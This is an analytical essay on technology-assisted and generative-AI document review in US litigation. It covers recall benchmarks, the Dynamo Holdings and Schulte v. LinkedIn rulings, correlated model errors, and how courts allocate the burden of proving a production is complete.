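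That is good evidence that people using software can outperform people working without it, even if they haven't learned the habits of the person who scores them. But the better method missed 36% of the documents that the topic author considered relevant.

Scores were much higher when the reviewer and the judge were the same person. Roger, the archivist, averaged 95% recall and 83% precision when his original review was scored against his own later judgments. Even so, the overlap between his first and second judgments ranged from 60% to 81% across the three questions he had to decide about the emails. Cormack and Grossman conclude that such measures "depend on who you ask, when you ask, and how often you ask".

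A similar limit has appeared in modern search. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) scored systems from 0 to 1, with higher scores for putting the most relevant results at the top. They estimated that ambiguity in people's relevance judgments sets a reasonable upper bound of about 0.81, and the best systems had reached 0.78 to 0.80. They suggest that a higher score might be a sign of overfitting, meaning a system has adapted to one set of judgments instead of becoming better at search. Some systems based on large language models already ranked noticeably lower when new people supplied the judgments.

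So software can score above 65%, but one should ask how independent the judge was when a score is above roughly that level. A party whose software found half of the documents can't use the 65% figure as an excuse, since better methods exist and other reviews have scored higher.

### Dynamo Holdings

A tax dispute shows how little a high recall figure can mean. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) claimed that transfers from one company to another, Dynamo Holdings, were disguised gifts to Dynamo's owners, while the companies called them loans. The IRS asked for everything on two backup tapes. The companies objected to the cost and to exposing private material, and proposed predictive coding instead. The IRS called the technology "unproven", but in 2014 Judge Ronald Buch of the US Tax Court allowed it and said the IRS could come back to court if the results looked incomplete.

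The two sides then cooperated unusually closely, according to eDiscovery Daily's *Cooperation in Predictive Coding Exercise Fails to Avoid Disputed Production*. The IRS supplied 76 search terms, which matched about 406,000 documents. The companies drew two 1,000-document samples from these, and the IRS coded both. When the companies' technicians reported that the software was performing poorly, the IRS coded at least 1,000 additional documents, chosen to include more responsive ones. It declined to code another validation sample after the technicians said this was unlikely to improve the model.

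Roitblat found that exchange puzzling in *Understanding Dynamo Holdings Predictive Coding* (2016), because a validation sample is meant to measure a model, not improve it. He also wondered why the parties, knowing the model was poor, hadn't tried more training or different software.

Instead, the companies gave the IRS a table of expected results at seven levels of recall. Four of them were:

| Recall target | Documents handed over | Expected responsive documents | Precision |
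|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 65% | 52,336 | 8,712 | 16.6% |
| 75% | 69,781 | 9,801 | 14.0% |
| 80% | 122,116 | 10,527 | 8.6% |
| 95% | 174,091 | 12,705 | 7.3% |

All of these results come from the same model and differ only in the relevance score at which the companies would stop handing over documents. The IRS chose 95% recall, which meant receiving about 43% of the collection. A random 43% would have contained about 43% of the responsive documents, so the software did considerably better than chance. But it only raised the share of responsive documents from about 3% in the collection to 7% in the production. Roitblat put F1 at about 13% and called the results "exceptionally poor".

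The 95% recall figure was itself uncertain. All seven expected numbers of responsive documents in the companies' table are multiples of 363 and are consistent with a sample that contained 37 responsive documents, each representing 363 in the collection. If so, the 95% target meant finding 35 of those 37, and the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 82% to 99%. The recall figure also leaves out any responsive documents that the 76 search terms missed.

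In early 2016 the companies delivered about 180,000 documents. The IRS found 5,796 of them responsive, less than half of the 12,705 that the companies had predicted, and returned the rest. Precision was about 3%. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the shortfall, because a count of 35 in a random sample is compatible with roughly 8,900 to 17,700 responsive documents.

Roitblat suggested that different people at the IRS might have coded the samples and the final production, or that the IRS had applied a looser test in training than when it decided what to keep. In either case, the reference standard changed between the prediction and the result. He concluded that true recall was probably well below 95%, but saw no way to estimate it. He thought the most likely causes of the poor performance were too few training examples and errors in coding them, not a failure of predictive coding in general.

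In June 2016 the IRS asked the court to order more documents. It relied on a list of 1,645 documents containing particular search terms and said the companies had withheld 1,353 of them. The companies answered that only 1,360 documents contained the terms, that they had already produced 440 of those, and that many of the others fell outside the relevant dates. In a report on Mondaq, the law firm Dentons puts the number of excluded documents at 765.

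If the IRS was right about all 1,353 documents and nothing else was missing, recall would have been 5,796 ÷ 7,149, or 81%. That would be better than any manual review in the 2011 study. But 81% is an upper limit, because the roughly 230,000 documents that the companies kept could have included more responsive ones.

Judge Buch refused the request in July 2016. According to eDiscovery Law's *Use of Predictive Coding was "Reasonable Inquiry"*, he was willing to assume that the response was flawed because recall was too low. But he thought the IRS was relying on two myths: that human review is the gold standard, and that a discovery response must be perfect. He cited a RAND report on how often human reviewers disagree, and pointed out that the rules require only a reasonable inquiry. He held that the response "was complete when they produced those documents", meaning the ones the algorithm had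 selected.

That last step leaves little room for absolute performance to matter, because if a party's response is complete once it hands over whatever the algorithm selects, low recall alone seems unlikely to make it incomplete. The ruling didn't apply a relative standard either, since nobody had measured how well people would have reviewed these documents. Evidence of human error in other reviews lowered expectations in general.

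The outcome is easier to defend on narrower grounds. The IRS had coded the training documents, chosen the recall target and declined the extra sample. According to Mondaq's *US Tax Court Gives Strong Boost to Computer Assisted Review*, the IRS identified no fault in the method in its motion and objected only to the results. As far as Roitblat knew, it didn't mention the gap between 12,705 and 5,796.

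Other judges had shown more interest in results. Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, wrote in his 2011 article *Search, Forward* that if a party challenged predictive coding in his court, he would want to know whether it had produced responsive documents "with reasonably high recall and high precision". He didn't specify how high, but the test is absolute, and the Dynamo production would have failed it on precision.

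### The case for accepting the software

Some software performed well by absolute standards. The two teams in the 2011 study averaged 77% recall and 85% precision, probably with some help from the Topic Authority. This counters the claim that TAR in general was weak, but it doesn't help a party whose own system performs like the one in Dynamo. Grossman and Cormack made this point themselves in 2021, writing that calling a method TAR does not establish that anyone has tested it.

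A second defense is proportionality. In the Dynamo table, raising the recall target from 75% to 80% would have produced 726 more responsive documents, but someone would have had to handle 52,335 more documents, or 72 for each additional responsive one. Raising it from 65% to 75% would have required handling only 16 for each. A court could reasonably decide that 75% was enough in one case and that a more important case justified going further.

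As Grossman and Cormack explained in 2011, Rule 26 limits the effort a party must make, but Rule 37(a)(4) treats an "incomplete" response as a failure to respond. Proportionality resolves this conflict by weighing the value of the missing documents against the cost of finding them. That requires at least a rough estimate of how many are missing, and showing that the software did as well as people doesn't provide one. If both have 50% recall, they perform equally well, but a cheap further search might still find half of the documents they both missed.

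The third defense is probably the strongest. TAR made recall visible, whereas lawyers using older methods seldom knew how much they were missing. In a 1985 study by David Blair and M. E. Maron, legal searchers looked through about 40,000 documents concerning a train accident in the San Francisco area. They believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but they had found about 20%. In a 2009 experiment that Grossman and Cormack also cite, most participants thought they had found 51% to 60% of the relevant documents, but their average recall was 7%.

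We know that the Dynamo review was poor because the companies published a table of expected results and the IRS counted what it received. The original Verizon lawyers had no such figures, and their review might have looked just as bad if they had measured it. It would be unreasonable to penalize TAR because its users measured its results.

However, Grossman and Cormack warn that even a random sample of 2,400 documents gives only a coarse estimate of recall. If 3% of the collection is responsive, the sample will contain about 72 responsive documents. An estimate of 75% recall would then have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, compared with the 2 points that vendors often quote for a sample of that size. They think such a sample might reveal a major failure but cannot guarantee success.

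### Doubting the benchmark

Advocates of TAR based two arguments on the fallibility of human judgment. The first was that people miss many documents, so software doesn't have to do very well to match them. The second was that human judgments make an unreliable reference standard, so the software's low scores understate its performance. Both can be partly true, but they weaken each other. If errors in the reference standard explain System C's recall of only 46%, they also help explain Team A's 49%, which weakens the evidence that people are bad at review. If Team A really did miss about half of the responsive documents, there is little reason to think System C did better.

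Neither argument shows that the software found enough of the responsive documents. Courts could as easily have responded to evidence of human error by asking whether manual review was a reasonable search. OrcaTec (2009) came close to asking this when it suggested that standard review "may be grossly under-delivering responsive documents". It recommended that lawyers at least measure the consistency and effectiveness of their reviewers. A year later, the company argued that any system that did as well as human review should count as reasonable.

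A relative standard is enough for the practical choice lawyers face. They can't wait for a perfect method, so they should choose the better of two imperfect ones, or the cheaper if both are equally good. It would have been unreasonable to keep paying $8.50 a document for manual review just because the cheaper alternative also missed documents.

Deciding which method is better is different from deciding whether its results are acceptable. Grossman and Cormack compare outdated discovery methods to bloodletting, which doctors gradually abandoned as evidence accumulated against it. A new treatment that did no worse than bloodletting would have passed a relative test, but patients would still have needed something better. Grossman and Cormack argue that courts need not presume a method reasonable just because lawyers have used it in the past, particularly when strong evidence shows it is less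 reliable than readily available alternatives.

The consistent response to the evidence would have been to measure manual review, keyword searches and TAR the same way, and then ask whether the documents each one missed were worth the cost of finding. In 2021 Grossman and Cormack were still objecting to the suggestion that only the TAR tool needed validation and that keyword searches and manual review should stay exempt, "as they have always been".

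## Are equal error rates enough if machines and people make different mistakes?

Recall gives every responsive document the same weight. An email arranging a meeting counts as much as an email admitting fraud, so two reviews with equal recall can leave the requesting party with very different evidence. A fair comparison also requires checking which documents each review missed, how much they mattered, and whether they had something in common.

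### What the human reviewers missed

In their 2011 article, Grossman and Cormack examined some of the documents behind their recall figures. They chose Topic 204 (destruction or retention of documents) and Topic 207 (football and gambling) because readers could easily follow them. They collected the documents that a professional reviewer had rejected, but that the technology-assisted team had selected and the Topic Authority had ruled responsive. There were 211, which they sorted by type of error:

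| Type of error | Topic 204 | Topic 207 | Total | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Inarguable: no reasonable reading of the request excludes the document | 98 | 39 | 137 | 65% |
| Interpretive: a reasonable reading might exclude it, but the written guidelines don't | 56 | 11 | 67 | 32% |
| Arguable: informed reviewers could disagree even with the guidelines | 6 | 1 | 7 | 3% |

(The article gives the last two shares as 31% and 4%.)

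One inarguable error involved an email asking a colleague for $80 in fantasy football dues. An interpretive error, on the topic about destroying documents, involved an automatic warning that a mailbox was nearly full, with instructions to delete old items. An arguable error involved a passing joke about watching "manly Monday night Football".

Most of the 211 documents that the reviewers missed plainly fell within the request. Their low recall on Topic 204 would have mattered less if most of those documents had been borderline. But a clearly responsive document can still be worthless as evidence, as the fantasy football email probably was. The sorting measured only how obvious each mistake was, so we can't tell from it how much the mistakes would have harmed the requesting party.

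Grossman and Cormack did the sorting themselves, and neither was neutral. Grossman had been the Topic Authority for Topic 204, and Cormack had helped produce the Waterloo results for Topic 207. The method also left out any document that both the reviewers and the software had missed. The article did not include a matching analysis of responsive documents that people found and the software missed, which would be needed to compare the two kinds of mistake.

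*Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review* (Grossman and Cormack, 2012) extended the exercise to all seven TREC topics and to documents that reviewers had wrongly selected. The Topic Authorities had overturned 2,652 of the reviewers' codes on appeal. For each topic, Grossman or Cormack reread up to 50 overturned codes in each direction. They judged that the Topic Authority was clearly right about nearly 90% of the documents and clearly wrong about roughly 5%, and that about 5% were arguable. They had expected most to be arguable.

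Grossman and Cormack acknowledged that they were not "at arm's length" from the exercise, and published the documents so that others could check their work. Cormack also reviewed a sample of Grossman's own decisions on Topic 204, and thought one was wrong and nine were arguable. Grossman then judged those ten documents again without seeing the earlier codes. She confirmed five of her decisions, reversed three and called two documents arguable. In all three reversals, she agreed with the first-pass reviewer she had overruled. This suggests that some of the reviewers' recorded errors weren't errors. It doesn't mean that half of Grossman's rulings were unreliable, because these ten documents were the hardest in the sample.

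### Random and systematic errors

An inarguable error can come from a tired reviewer or from one who has misunderstood the request. Roitblat and colleagues distinguish these two sources of disagreement. Random variation is unrelated to the document, as when a distracted reviewer rejects something he or she would have accepted an hour earlier. Systematic variation comes from stable differences in how people read documents, including differences in strategy. The Topic Authorities at TREC 2008 wrote that lawyers define responsiveness more broadly or narrowly depending on the opponent and the risks of handing over documents. They thought this was why lawyers could not completely automate document review.

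Roitblat and colleagues disagreed with that explanation. Software can learn a lawyer's judgments, even biased ones, if they follow consistently from what the documents contain. This helps a legal team that wants the software to follow its strategy. But if the lawyer who trains the software reads a request too narrowly, the software can apply that reading to a million documents.

They also pointed out that consistent software may agree with an inconsistent human review more often than a second person does, as the perfect system did in the earlier example of a flawed reference review. But software can agree more often and still make a serious systematic mistake. Suppose two reviewers understand a request perfectly, but each makes random mistakes on 10% of documents. They will agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

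Now suppose the software makes no random mistakes but gets every spreadsheet wrong, and spreadsheets make up 5% of the collection. It will agree with either reviewer on 86% of documents (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1). It still scores higher than the second reviewer, even though that reviewer codes 90% of the spreadsheets correctly. Software can therefore get a better agreement score, like those in the Verizon study, while failing completely on one kind of document.

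### Two reviews with 75% recall

Suppose a collection contains 1,000 responsive documents, ten of which will decide the case, and two reviews each have 75% recall. Review A misses documents at random, so each of the ten has a 25% chance of being missed. Review B finds all 750 ordinary emails and memos but misses all 250 messages in which employees used slang to discuss bribes.

| | Review A | Review B, if the ten are ordinary emails | Review B, if the ten are in slang |
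|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average number of key documents found | 7.5 | 10 | 0 |
| Chance of finding at least one | Over 99.99% | 100% | 0% |
| Chance of finding all ten | About 6% | 100% | 0% |

If any one of the ten documents would prove the bribery, Review A is much safer, because it has only about a one-in-a-million chance of missing them all. Review B would miss them all if they were in slang. But if the requesting party needs all ten, perhaps because each concerns a different bribe, Review A will usually fail, while Review B will succeed if the documents are ordinary emails. Random errors can therefore do more harm than systematic ones. However, people discussing bribes have a reason to use slang, so the key documents are more likely to be among those that Review B misses.

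Reviews A and B don't represent all human and software reviews. Human reviewers who don't know the slang will miss the same messages as Review B, and a bad briefing can make a whole team miss them. A second, independent reading would find about three-quarters of the documents Review A missed, while running Review B's software again with the same training would find none of the missing messages.

Whether different mistakes help or hurt depends on how lawyers combine the reviews. If two reviews each have 75% recall and their misses are unrelated, keeping every document that either review selects raises recall to about 94%. Keeping only documents that both select lowers it to about 56%. The second method is common in TAR, where people screen the software's selections before production. Grossman and Cormack (2021), replying to an article that defended human reviewers, noted that this screening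 increases precision at the expense of recall. The people remove some responsive documents the software found and don't recover any it missed.

### Meeting a recall target while withholding what matters

The producing party usually runs the software, and some of that party's choices affect which documents the software misses. A dishonest party could use those choices to hide evidence. Guha, Henderson and Zambrano (2022) describe how in *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech*. Suppose the responsive documents are 800 technical reports and 200 emails. A party that finds 700 of the reports and 50 of the emails can truthfully report 75% recall, although its recall is 87.5% for reports and only 25% for emails.

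Guha and colleagues illustrate the danger with Qualcomm's patent case against Broadcom. Broadcom argued that Qualcomm had given up its patent rights by taking part in a standards group called the Joint Video Team (JVT). Qualcomm denied taking part, but the trial revealed that it had failed to produce 21 emails from the group's mailing list. Later searches found thousands of other relevant documents. Qualcomm had not used TAR, but Guha and colleagues ask how a party could have used it to hide the emails.

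One way to hide damaging documents is to combine requests. If 100,000 documents are responsive to a broad request about patents and only 21 emails are responsive to a request about the JVT, a single model for both requests will learn mostly about patents. Missing all 21 emails would reduce overall recall by about 0.02 percentage points. A party could also leave JVT emails out of the training examples, code marginal documents as responsive to reach its recall target with harmless material, or stop the review before the software reaches the damaging documents. Software set to recognize only the 20,000 most common words might also miss the emails by treating "JVT" as an unknown word.

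Guha and colleagues tested part of this idea in a small simulation. They hid notes from a JVT meeting among 1,329 non-responsive emails and trained a simple program, starting with one JVT email as an example. The program classified the notes as non-responsive with high confidence until around the 400th round of coding. A party that stopped earlier would have missed the notes, which were the only other responsive document. The researchers warn that other programs might behave differently.

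Easy documents can also raise overall recall without any attempt to hide others. In Epic Games' antitrust case against Apple, the plaintiffs said that 2.2 million of the 3.8 million documents Apple produced were versions of one automatically generated email. They argued that Apple could report more than 75% recall while finding only 57% of the other responsive documents. The arithmetic is plausible if all 3.8 million documents were responsive and Apple had found every version of the email. The remaining 1.6 million would then be 57% of about 2.8 million other responsive documents, and overall recall would be 3.8 million out of 5.0 million, or 76%. The plaintiffs were objecting to a proposed way of measuring the review, which is not a finding that Apple had hidden anything.

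People can steer manual review too. A lawyer can give reviewers a narrow definition of responsiveness or choose keywords that avoid the worst documents, and no TAR was involved when the Qualcomm emails went missing. Guha and colleagues accept that parties could always abuse discovery, but they argue that one model can repeat a mistake across millions of documents, and that fewer people read the documents, so the mistake is less likely to be noticed. A reassuring recall figure may also make judges less suspicious.

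Even so, the paper concludes that abuse is "possible but preventable" and that the system is probably better off with TAR. Courts can already punish deliberate concealment. Continuous active learning is harder to manipulate through the training examples, because lawyers keep coding the documents that the software ranks highest. The paper cites a 2015 simulation by Cormack and Grossman in which this method achieved high recall on each part of a multi-part request, but calls for tests on a wider range of data. Its examples show how a party could abuse TAR, but it says nobody has enough data to know how often producing parties do so.

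Their main remedy is to report recall separately for each request and each type or cluster of documents. This would reveal the 25% recall for emails in their example, even with a fairly small sample. If a validation sample contains 72 responsive documents, about 14 will be emails. An estimate of 25% recall will then have a wide margin of error, about 23 percentage points, but it will still be precise enough to distinguish 25% from 87.5%.

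Measuring recall from a random sample wouldn't work for the 21 JVT emails. If they were among 100,021 responsive documents, a random sample of 72 would have only a 1.5% chance of including any of them. Guha and colleagues acknowledge that measuring recall for very small groups may be infeasible. Broadcom learned of the emails by using search terms and questioning witnesses, and a requesting party still needs those methods when a few documents could decide the case.

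### When many people use the same system

If producing parties in a hundred lawsuits use software that misses the same slang, the requesting parties may all lose the same kind of evidence. Human teams might make as many mistakes in total, but tired reviewers on different teams are not especially likely to miss the same kind of message. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm.

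Using different systems may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another set the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

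Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms filling the same kind of job, each interviewing its top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants independently at random, only 0.3% would have received no interviews (0.75 to the 20th power). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. This 20% doesn't measure wrongful rejections, because 20 perfect judges would all choose the same quarter and leave 75% without an interview. The paper also cites a theoretical argument that monoculture can benefit applicants on average, because those who get offers have more firms to choose from.

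Whether software is worse than people in this respect depends on how similar people's mistakes are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) makes a rough comparison for forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Earlier research had typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Because the human figures come from separate research, differences in the questions may explain some of this large gap.

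*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar problem in law. Models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of them, but the vote often missed the correct answer.

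The effect of correlated errors also depends on how many errors each system makes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that applies equally well to missed documents. If two reviews miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the responsive documents, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then:

share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

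Two reviews that each miss 25% of relevant documents will both miss about 6% of them if their misses are uncorrelated, 10% if the correlation is 0.2 and 21% if it is 0.8. Halving each review's miss rate to 12.5% would cut that 21% to about 10%, even with the correlation still at 0.8. Improving accuracy can therefore help more than choosing reviewers that make different mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers on models' internal activity to measure how often two models accepted the same false claim. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared false acceptances only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, shared false acceptances rose slightly.

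The Verizon study allows a similar calculation for document review. Teams A and B each found about half of the documents that the original lawyers had selected, and together they found 71.5%. The two software systems together found 72.1%. By the formula, the correlation between misses was about 0.20 for the teams and 0.09 for the systems. The systems' misses were no more alike than the teams', at least in this one matter with the original coding as the standard.

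That result is reassuring about two companies' systems from before 2010, but it doesn't cover a situation where many parties use the same system. Traditional TAR has some protection against monoculture because lawyers train a new model for each case, although a flaw in how the software reads files could affect every case. A general-purpose language model starts each case with the same earlier training. If it misclassifies some kind of document, it may make the same mistake in many unrelated lawsuits unless the lawyers notice and correct it.

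## How did the standard move the burden of proof in court?

Before TAR, a requesting party that suspected a production was incomplete had to give the judge a reason to think so. When producing parties began to propose software, their opponents wanted them to prove that it worked. The claim that software was no worse than human review helped defeat that demand. By 2016 judges were largely treating TAR like any other way of finding documents, and in 2026 a federal judge in California did the same for generative AI.

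In these disputes a court has to decide who must show what, and when. A judge could require the producing party to prove in advance that its software is accurate, to report recall when the review ends, or to do nothing until the requesting party finds something missing. Over time the rulings moved toward the last option. Judges rarely discussed the burden of proof explicitly, though. Some were approving terms the producing party had offered, so their rulings don't show what they would have imposed on an unwilling party.

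### From Da Silva Moore to Hyles

Five women sued the advertising group Publicis and its public relations subsidiary, MSL, for sex discrimination. MSL proposed using predictive coding to search about three million emails. The plaintiffs accepted the technology in principle but objected to how MSL planned to use it. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), Peck approved the use of predictive coding, apparently the first judge to do so. He called manual review's reputation as the gold standard "a myth", and cited Roitblat and colleagues and Grossman and Cormack as evidence.

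Peck also said he would ask a requesting party that opposed the software outright what method it suggested instead. Reading three million emails by hand was too expensive, and keyword searches usually missed too much. Under this approach, a requesting party can't win just by raising doubts about the software, because it also has to name a better method at a reasonable price. The relative standard is most persuasive here because MSL had to search the emails somehow.

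The studies did not end MSL's obligations, however. Under the protocol, which is the plan for searching and producing electronic documents, MSL would:

1. code a random sample of 2,399 emails to train the software, along with other documents that it picked by judgment or found with both sides' keywords;
2. carry out seven more rounds of training, coding at least 500 documents in each;
3. check another random sample of 2,399 from the documents the software had rejected; and
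4. show the plaintiffs every document it coded in these steps, including the irrelevant ones, unless legal privilege protected it.

MSL had also wanted to review and produce only the 40,000 documents that the software ranked highest, at an estimated cost of $200,000. Peck rejected this as "a pig in a poke", because nobody yet knew what lay below the cutoff. He said the cutoff wouldn't work if it would leave out many highly responsive documents.

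The plaintiffs complained that nobody had said how many relevant documents could turn up in the final sample before the review counted as a failure. Peck thought it was too early to set a limit. One "smoking gun" among the rejected documents might justify retraining the software, while several documents that added nothing to the case might not matter. That difference in importance is a good reason not to rely on recall alone, but leaving the limit open also allowed MSL to begin without committing to any level of performance, relative or absolute.

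In the first Dynamo ruling in 2014, Judge Buch put the burden on the requesting party more plainly. He compared choosing between people and software to choosing whether a paralegal or a senior lawyer reads paper documents, a decision courts normally leave to the producing party. The IRS could file another motion if it believed the eventual response was incomplete and could "support that belief". It did so in 2016 and lost, despite its list of missing documents.

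Peck returned to the subject in *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015), a dispute between two mining companies that had agreed on a TAR protocol. He wrote that it was by then "black letter law" that courts will permit a producing party to use TAR if it wants to. He added that it was "inappropriate to hold TAR to a higher standard than keywords or manual review", because if TAR alone attracted extra challenges, parties might spend more arguing about it than they saved by using it.

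The principle that technology-assisted review (TAR) should be held to "no higher standard" than keyword searches or manual review turned a comparison of accuracy into a rule about proof. But the principle can mean either that parties must measure all three methods or that they need not measure any. Hardly anyone measured keyword searches or manual review, so in practice equal treatment probably meant that TAR users had less to prove. The evidence of human error supported measuring all three methods at least as well as it supported measuring none.

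In *Hyles v. New York City* (2016), the roles were reversed. Hyles, who was suing the city for discrimination, wanted it to use TAR, but the city preferred keywords. Peck agreed that TAR was generally cheaper and better but refused to order it. He relied on Principle 6 of the Sedona Conference, a nonprofit through which lawyers and judges publish influential guidance on discovery. Under that principle, the responding party is best placed to choose how to search its own files. Peck thought that refusing to use TAR might someday be unreasonable, but was not yet.

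According to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* (2026), Peck's three opinions made TAR acceptable, then routine, then a choice that belongs to the responding party. Evidence that software did better than people therefore helped a responding party that wanted to use software, but was of little use to a requesting party that wanted its opponent to use something better than keywords.

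### Schulte v. LinkedIn

Subscribers to LinkedIn's Premium service sued the company, alleging that it had monopolized professional social networking and overcharged them. LinkedIn planned to find responsive documents using Relativity aiR, a tool built on a large language model. Lawyers describe what they are looking for in ordinary language, and the tool gives a recommendation for each document, with supporting passages and an explanation.

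LinkedIn would first narrow the files of 19 people with 25 search strings, which left 204,444 documents. When the plaintiffs asked for more information, LinkedIn told them that the tool had no training set and would make the final decision on responsiveness, and that people would check samples from each category. People would therefore not read most of the documents at this stage.

The plaintiffs asked the court to make LinkedIn run the tool on all the files without applying the search strings first. They also wanted LinkedIn to disclose its error rate, the number of people checking the results and its estimates of elusion, which is the share of rejected documents that are responsive. On June 30, 2026, Judge Laurel Beeler, a federal magistrate judge in the Northern District of California, denied all these requests.

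Judge Beeler said the plaintiffs had not shown that any of the search strings were too narrow. The files of just two employees came to about 800 gigabytes, so searching everything would be a substantial burden. She still ordered the two sides to discuss the strings within 21 days, and allowed the plaintiffs to return to court if LinkedIn refused changes they wanted.

The judge treated the request for figures as "discovery on discovery", meaning an inquiry into how a party looked for documents rather than the facts of the lawsuit. eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant’s Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) quotes at length her two reasons for denying it. First, an earlier order in the case required the parties only to disclose that they intended to use TAR, and LinkedIn had done more than that. Second, under a 2024 ruling in *Taylor v. Google*, a party seeking such information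 must show "a specific deficiency" in the production, not "mere speculation". The plaintiffs had named only one deficiency, the size of the document set.

In *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (Peck, 2026), Peck, who had by then left the bench, and his law firm colleague Reema Holz call this the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final decisions on responsiveness. They also point out that the plaintiffs never challenged that use. Judge Beeler therefore did not have to decide whether the tool was as accurate as human reviewers, and LinkedIn did not have to prove it. She called aiR "a form of Technology Assisted Review" (TAR) and so applied the legal treatment of TAR to it. The evidence for TAR applies less readily to aiR, because the studies Peck cited in 2012 had tested quite different software.

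Peck and Holz see the *Schulte* ruling as an extension of *Da Silva Moore*. That is a fair description of the law, since Peck had recommended disclosure in 2012 but had not made it a general requirement. But the requesting party learned much less in *Schulte*, where the plaintiffs received the search strings and a description of the process, than in *Da Silva Moore*, where they could see the documents that trained the software and a sample of what it rejected.

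The order does not bind other courts, and not every tribunal has gone as far. ComplexDiscovery contrasts it with *Gormsen v. Meta*, where in December 2025 the UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal neither required nor prohibited AI-assisted review. The tribunal considered AI appropriate where it helps human reviewers under rigorous checks.

### Showing a deficiency without the figures

The obvious objection to *Schulte* is that it is circular. The requesting party must show that the production is deficient to get the error figures, but it would need those figures to find a deficiency. As ComplexDiscovery points out, only the producing party has the data for measuring elusion.

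An example with LinkedIn's 204,444 documents shows how little a production can reveal. Suppose the software selects 20,000 documents, all of them responsive, and rejects the other 184,444. Recall then depends entirely on the documents that the plaintiffs can't see:

| Elusion rate | Responsive documents missed | Recall |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 1,844 | 92% |
| 3% | 5,533 | 78% |
| 10% | 18,444 | 52% |

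The plaintiffs would receive the same number of documents in all three cases. Even these recall figures would not count any documents the search strings had removed before the software started.

The most general defense of the courts' approach is Sedona Principle 6, but it is mainly an argument about who should choose the method. A company may know best how to search its own files and still search them badly, and it has an interest in not finding some of what is there. Peck himself doubted how much producing parties know. In *Da Silva Moore* he compared the usual way of choosing keywords to the children's game Go Fish, and remarked that the responding party's lawyers often don't know what is in their own client's "cards".

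Work-product protection is a stronger objection to some disclosure requests than to others. It protects materials that lawyers prepare for a lawsuit, so that opponents can't take advantage of their thinking. The examples lawyers pick to train the software, or the instructions they write for a language model, may well reveal how they see the case. *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026), republished by ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, cites two rulings, *Warner v. Gilbarco* and *Morgan v. V2X*, that protected litigants' own prompts. But an elusion rate or a recall estimate reveals very little about strategy, so a court could require a party to disclose those figures and still protect its prompts.

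Peck's worry in *Rio Tinto* about the cost of disputes also depends on what the requesting party asks for. MSL expected to pay $5 a document for review, and at that price a sample of 2,399 would cost about $12,000. Many producing parties will draw such a sample anyway, and Peck and Holz still consider elusion, precision and recall important parts of a defensible review. Sharing an existing figure costs almost nothing. The main expense is the argument that may follow, as the requesting party questions who coded the sample, how broadly they read the request and whether the result is good enough. Judges have reason to fear that argument, particularly because no rule sets a sufficient level of recall, but the lack of a rule also gives the requesting party a reason to want the number.

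A requesting party can sometimes tell that documents are missing. A reply may appear without the email it answers, or another company may hold a message that the producing party should also have had. ComplexDiscovery advises requesting parties to compare a production with other sources and track missing threads and employees. The objection is therefore not completely circular, and *Taylor v. Google* leaves open a challenge by a party that finds such evidence.

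Whether a requesting party can detect missing documents from gaps in what it received depends on the kind of mistake the software made. If the software misses emails at random, it will leave incomplete conversations, but if it misses every message in a particular slang, it may remove the replies along with the originals and leave no visible gap. The requesting party also needs to have received enough documents to find a pattern, which makes an early challenge difficult.

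*Schulte* shows that a requesting party may have to prove both that something is missing and that it matters. The plaintiffs separately asked for executives' text messages, and their best evidence was a screenshot of texts about topics for a quarterly business review. According to ACEDS, Judge Beeler thought the texts probably duplicated the substance of the final documents for the review, which LinkedIn had already produced. This wasn't a ruling about the accuracy of aiR, since the parties had agreed in advance to exclude text messages unless there was good cause.

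The best answer to the circularity objection is sampling at the end of the review. In *Rio Tinto*, Peck suggested that requesting parties didn't necessarily need to see the training documents, because they could check the work in other ways, such as estimating recall at the end, looking for gaps in the production and examining a sample of the rejected documents. This is a sensible compromise, because the requesting party can check the results without the producing party having to disclose its methods.

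*Schulte* keeps only part of that bargain. The requesting party can look for gaps but can't get the elusion estimate unless the producing party consents or there is a specific deficiency. The objection is therefore strongest against a court that cites sampling as its reason for not requiring disclosure at the start but doesn't require the producing party to disclose the sampling results.

### Agreeing on disclosure in advance

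A requesting party can try to negotiate for the figures before the review begins, as the plaintiffs did in the Broiler Chicken antitrust litigation. A week after *Schulte*, Judge Robert Illman of the same district entered an agreed protocol in *James v. Cerebras*. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) reports that the protocol requires logs of changes to the prompts, a sample of rejected documents at a 95% confidence level and an elusion rate of no more than 3%. ACEDS adds that a party planning to narrow the collection with search terms before using AI must say so and let the other side sample the documents the terms excluded.

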